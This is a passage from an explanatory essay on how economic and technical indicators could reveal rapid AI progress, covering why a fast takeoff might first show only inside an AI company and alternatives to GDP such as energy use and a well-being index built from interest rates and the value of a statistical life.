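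The measures near the start of the sequence are growing very quickly, while productivity and GDP are close to normal. This fits the early years of a slow takeoff, an ordinary investment boom, or the period just before a fast takeoff.

The earliest measure is the length of the tasks a model can do, but METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its current test tasks are too short. The test might not distinguish a newer model that could do month-long tasks from one that could do two-day tasks.

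### The order in a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff could leave most of the measures in the table unchanged until it was over. Suppose a company with a million chips finds an algorithm that makes its AI ten times as capable. It keeps using the same chips in the same buildings, so its computing capacity, electricity use and investment stay the same. If it moves half of its chips from serving customers to research, its revenue may fall. There would be no reason for productivity or GDP to change until other companies could use the new AI.

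The first signs would appear inside the AI company, in its own test results and in the share of its research done by AI. Another early sign would be a shift of computing power from serving customers to research. Outsiders would probably miss this shift, since even Korinek and McKelvey had to guess how companies divide their computing power.

A fast takeoff that needed many more chips would be easier to notice, because companies would have to order them from a few manufacturers and find power for them, which takes months or years. Even then, national electricity figures could be slow to show it. If AI data centres used 2% of a country's electricity and doubled their use in a year, total generation would rise by 2%, and a hot summer or cold winter can have a similar effect. Electricity use at individual data centres would be a much earlier sign.

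The tracker's 12 indicators measure economic impact directly. The team chose them over more speculative leading indicators, and none measures AI capabilities or AI companies' research. Yet when the lab launched the project in June 2026, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on lagging indicators of AI's effects. The tracker can help establish that the economy has changed, but it is poorly suited to warning of a fast takeoff.

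### A different index for each question

Trammell doubts that any single index could replace GDP for general use. He suggests choosing one according to what people want to know.

He would track energy consumption to measure the physical scale of the economy. It needs no price index, so a collapse in the price of AI would not distort it. But it is a poor guide to how much useful work people get from each unit of energy. Nordhaus roughly estimated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer built in the 1940s.

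To measure well-being, Trammell would combine interest rates with the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. People will pay more when life is better, but also when they are so rich that a dollar matters less to them. Interest rates help separate these explanations because, in simple models, they reflect how quickly an extra dollar is becoming less valuable to people.

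In the simplest case, without uncertainty, this gives

growth in well-being = *v* − (*r* − *ρ*)

where *v* is the growth rate of the value people place on a year of life, *r* is the real interest rate and *ρ* is impatience. If that value grows by 5% a year, the interest rate is 4% and impatience is 1%, well-being grows by 2% a year. An index like this could register the benefit of new goods that slow GDP growth. But interest rates respond to many other things, and estimates of what people would pay for safety vary widely, so it would be hard to use for detecting a sudden change.

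Trammell tentatively accepts real GDP growth as a measure of how fast the world feels as if it is changing, provided that people divide their attention among goods roughly as they divide their spending. This is a much narrower use than measuring prosperity or technological progress. Even then, GDP growth would miss a free AI doctor or a secret research project, since people spend nothing on either.
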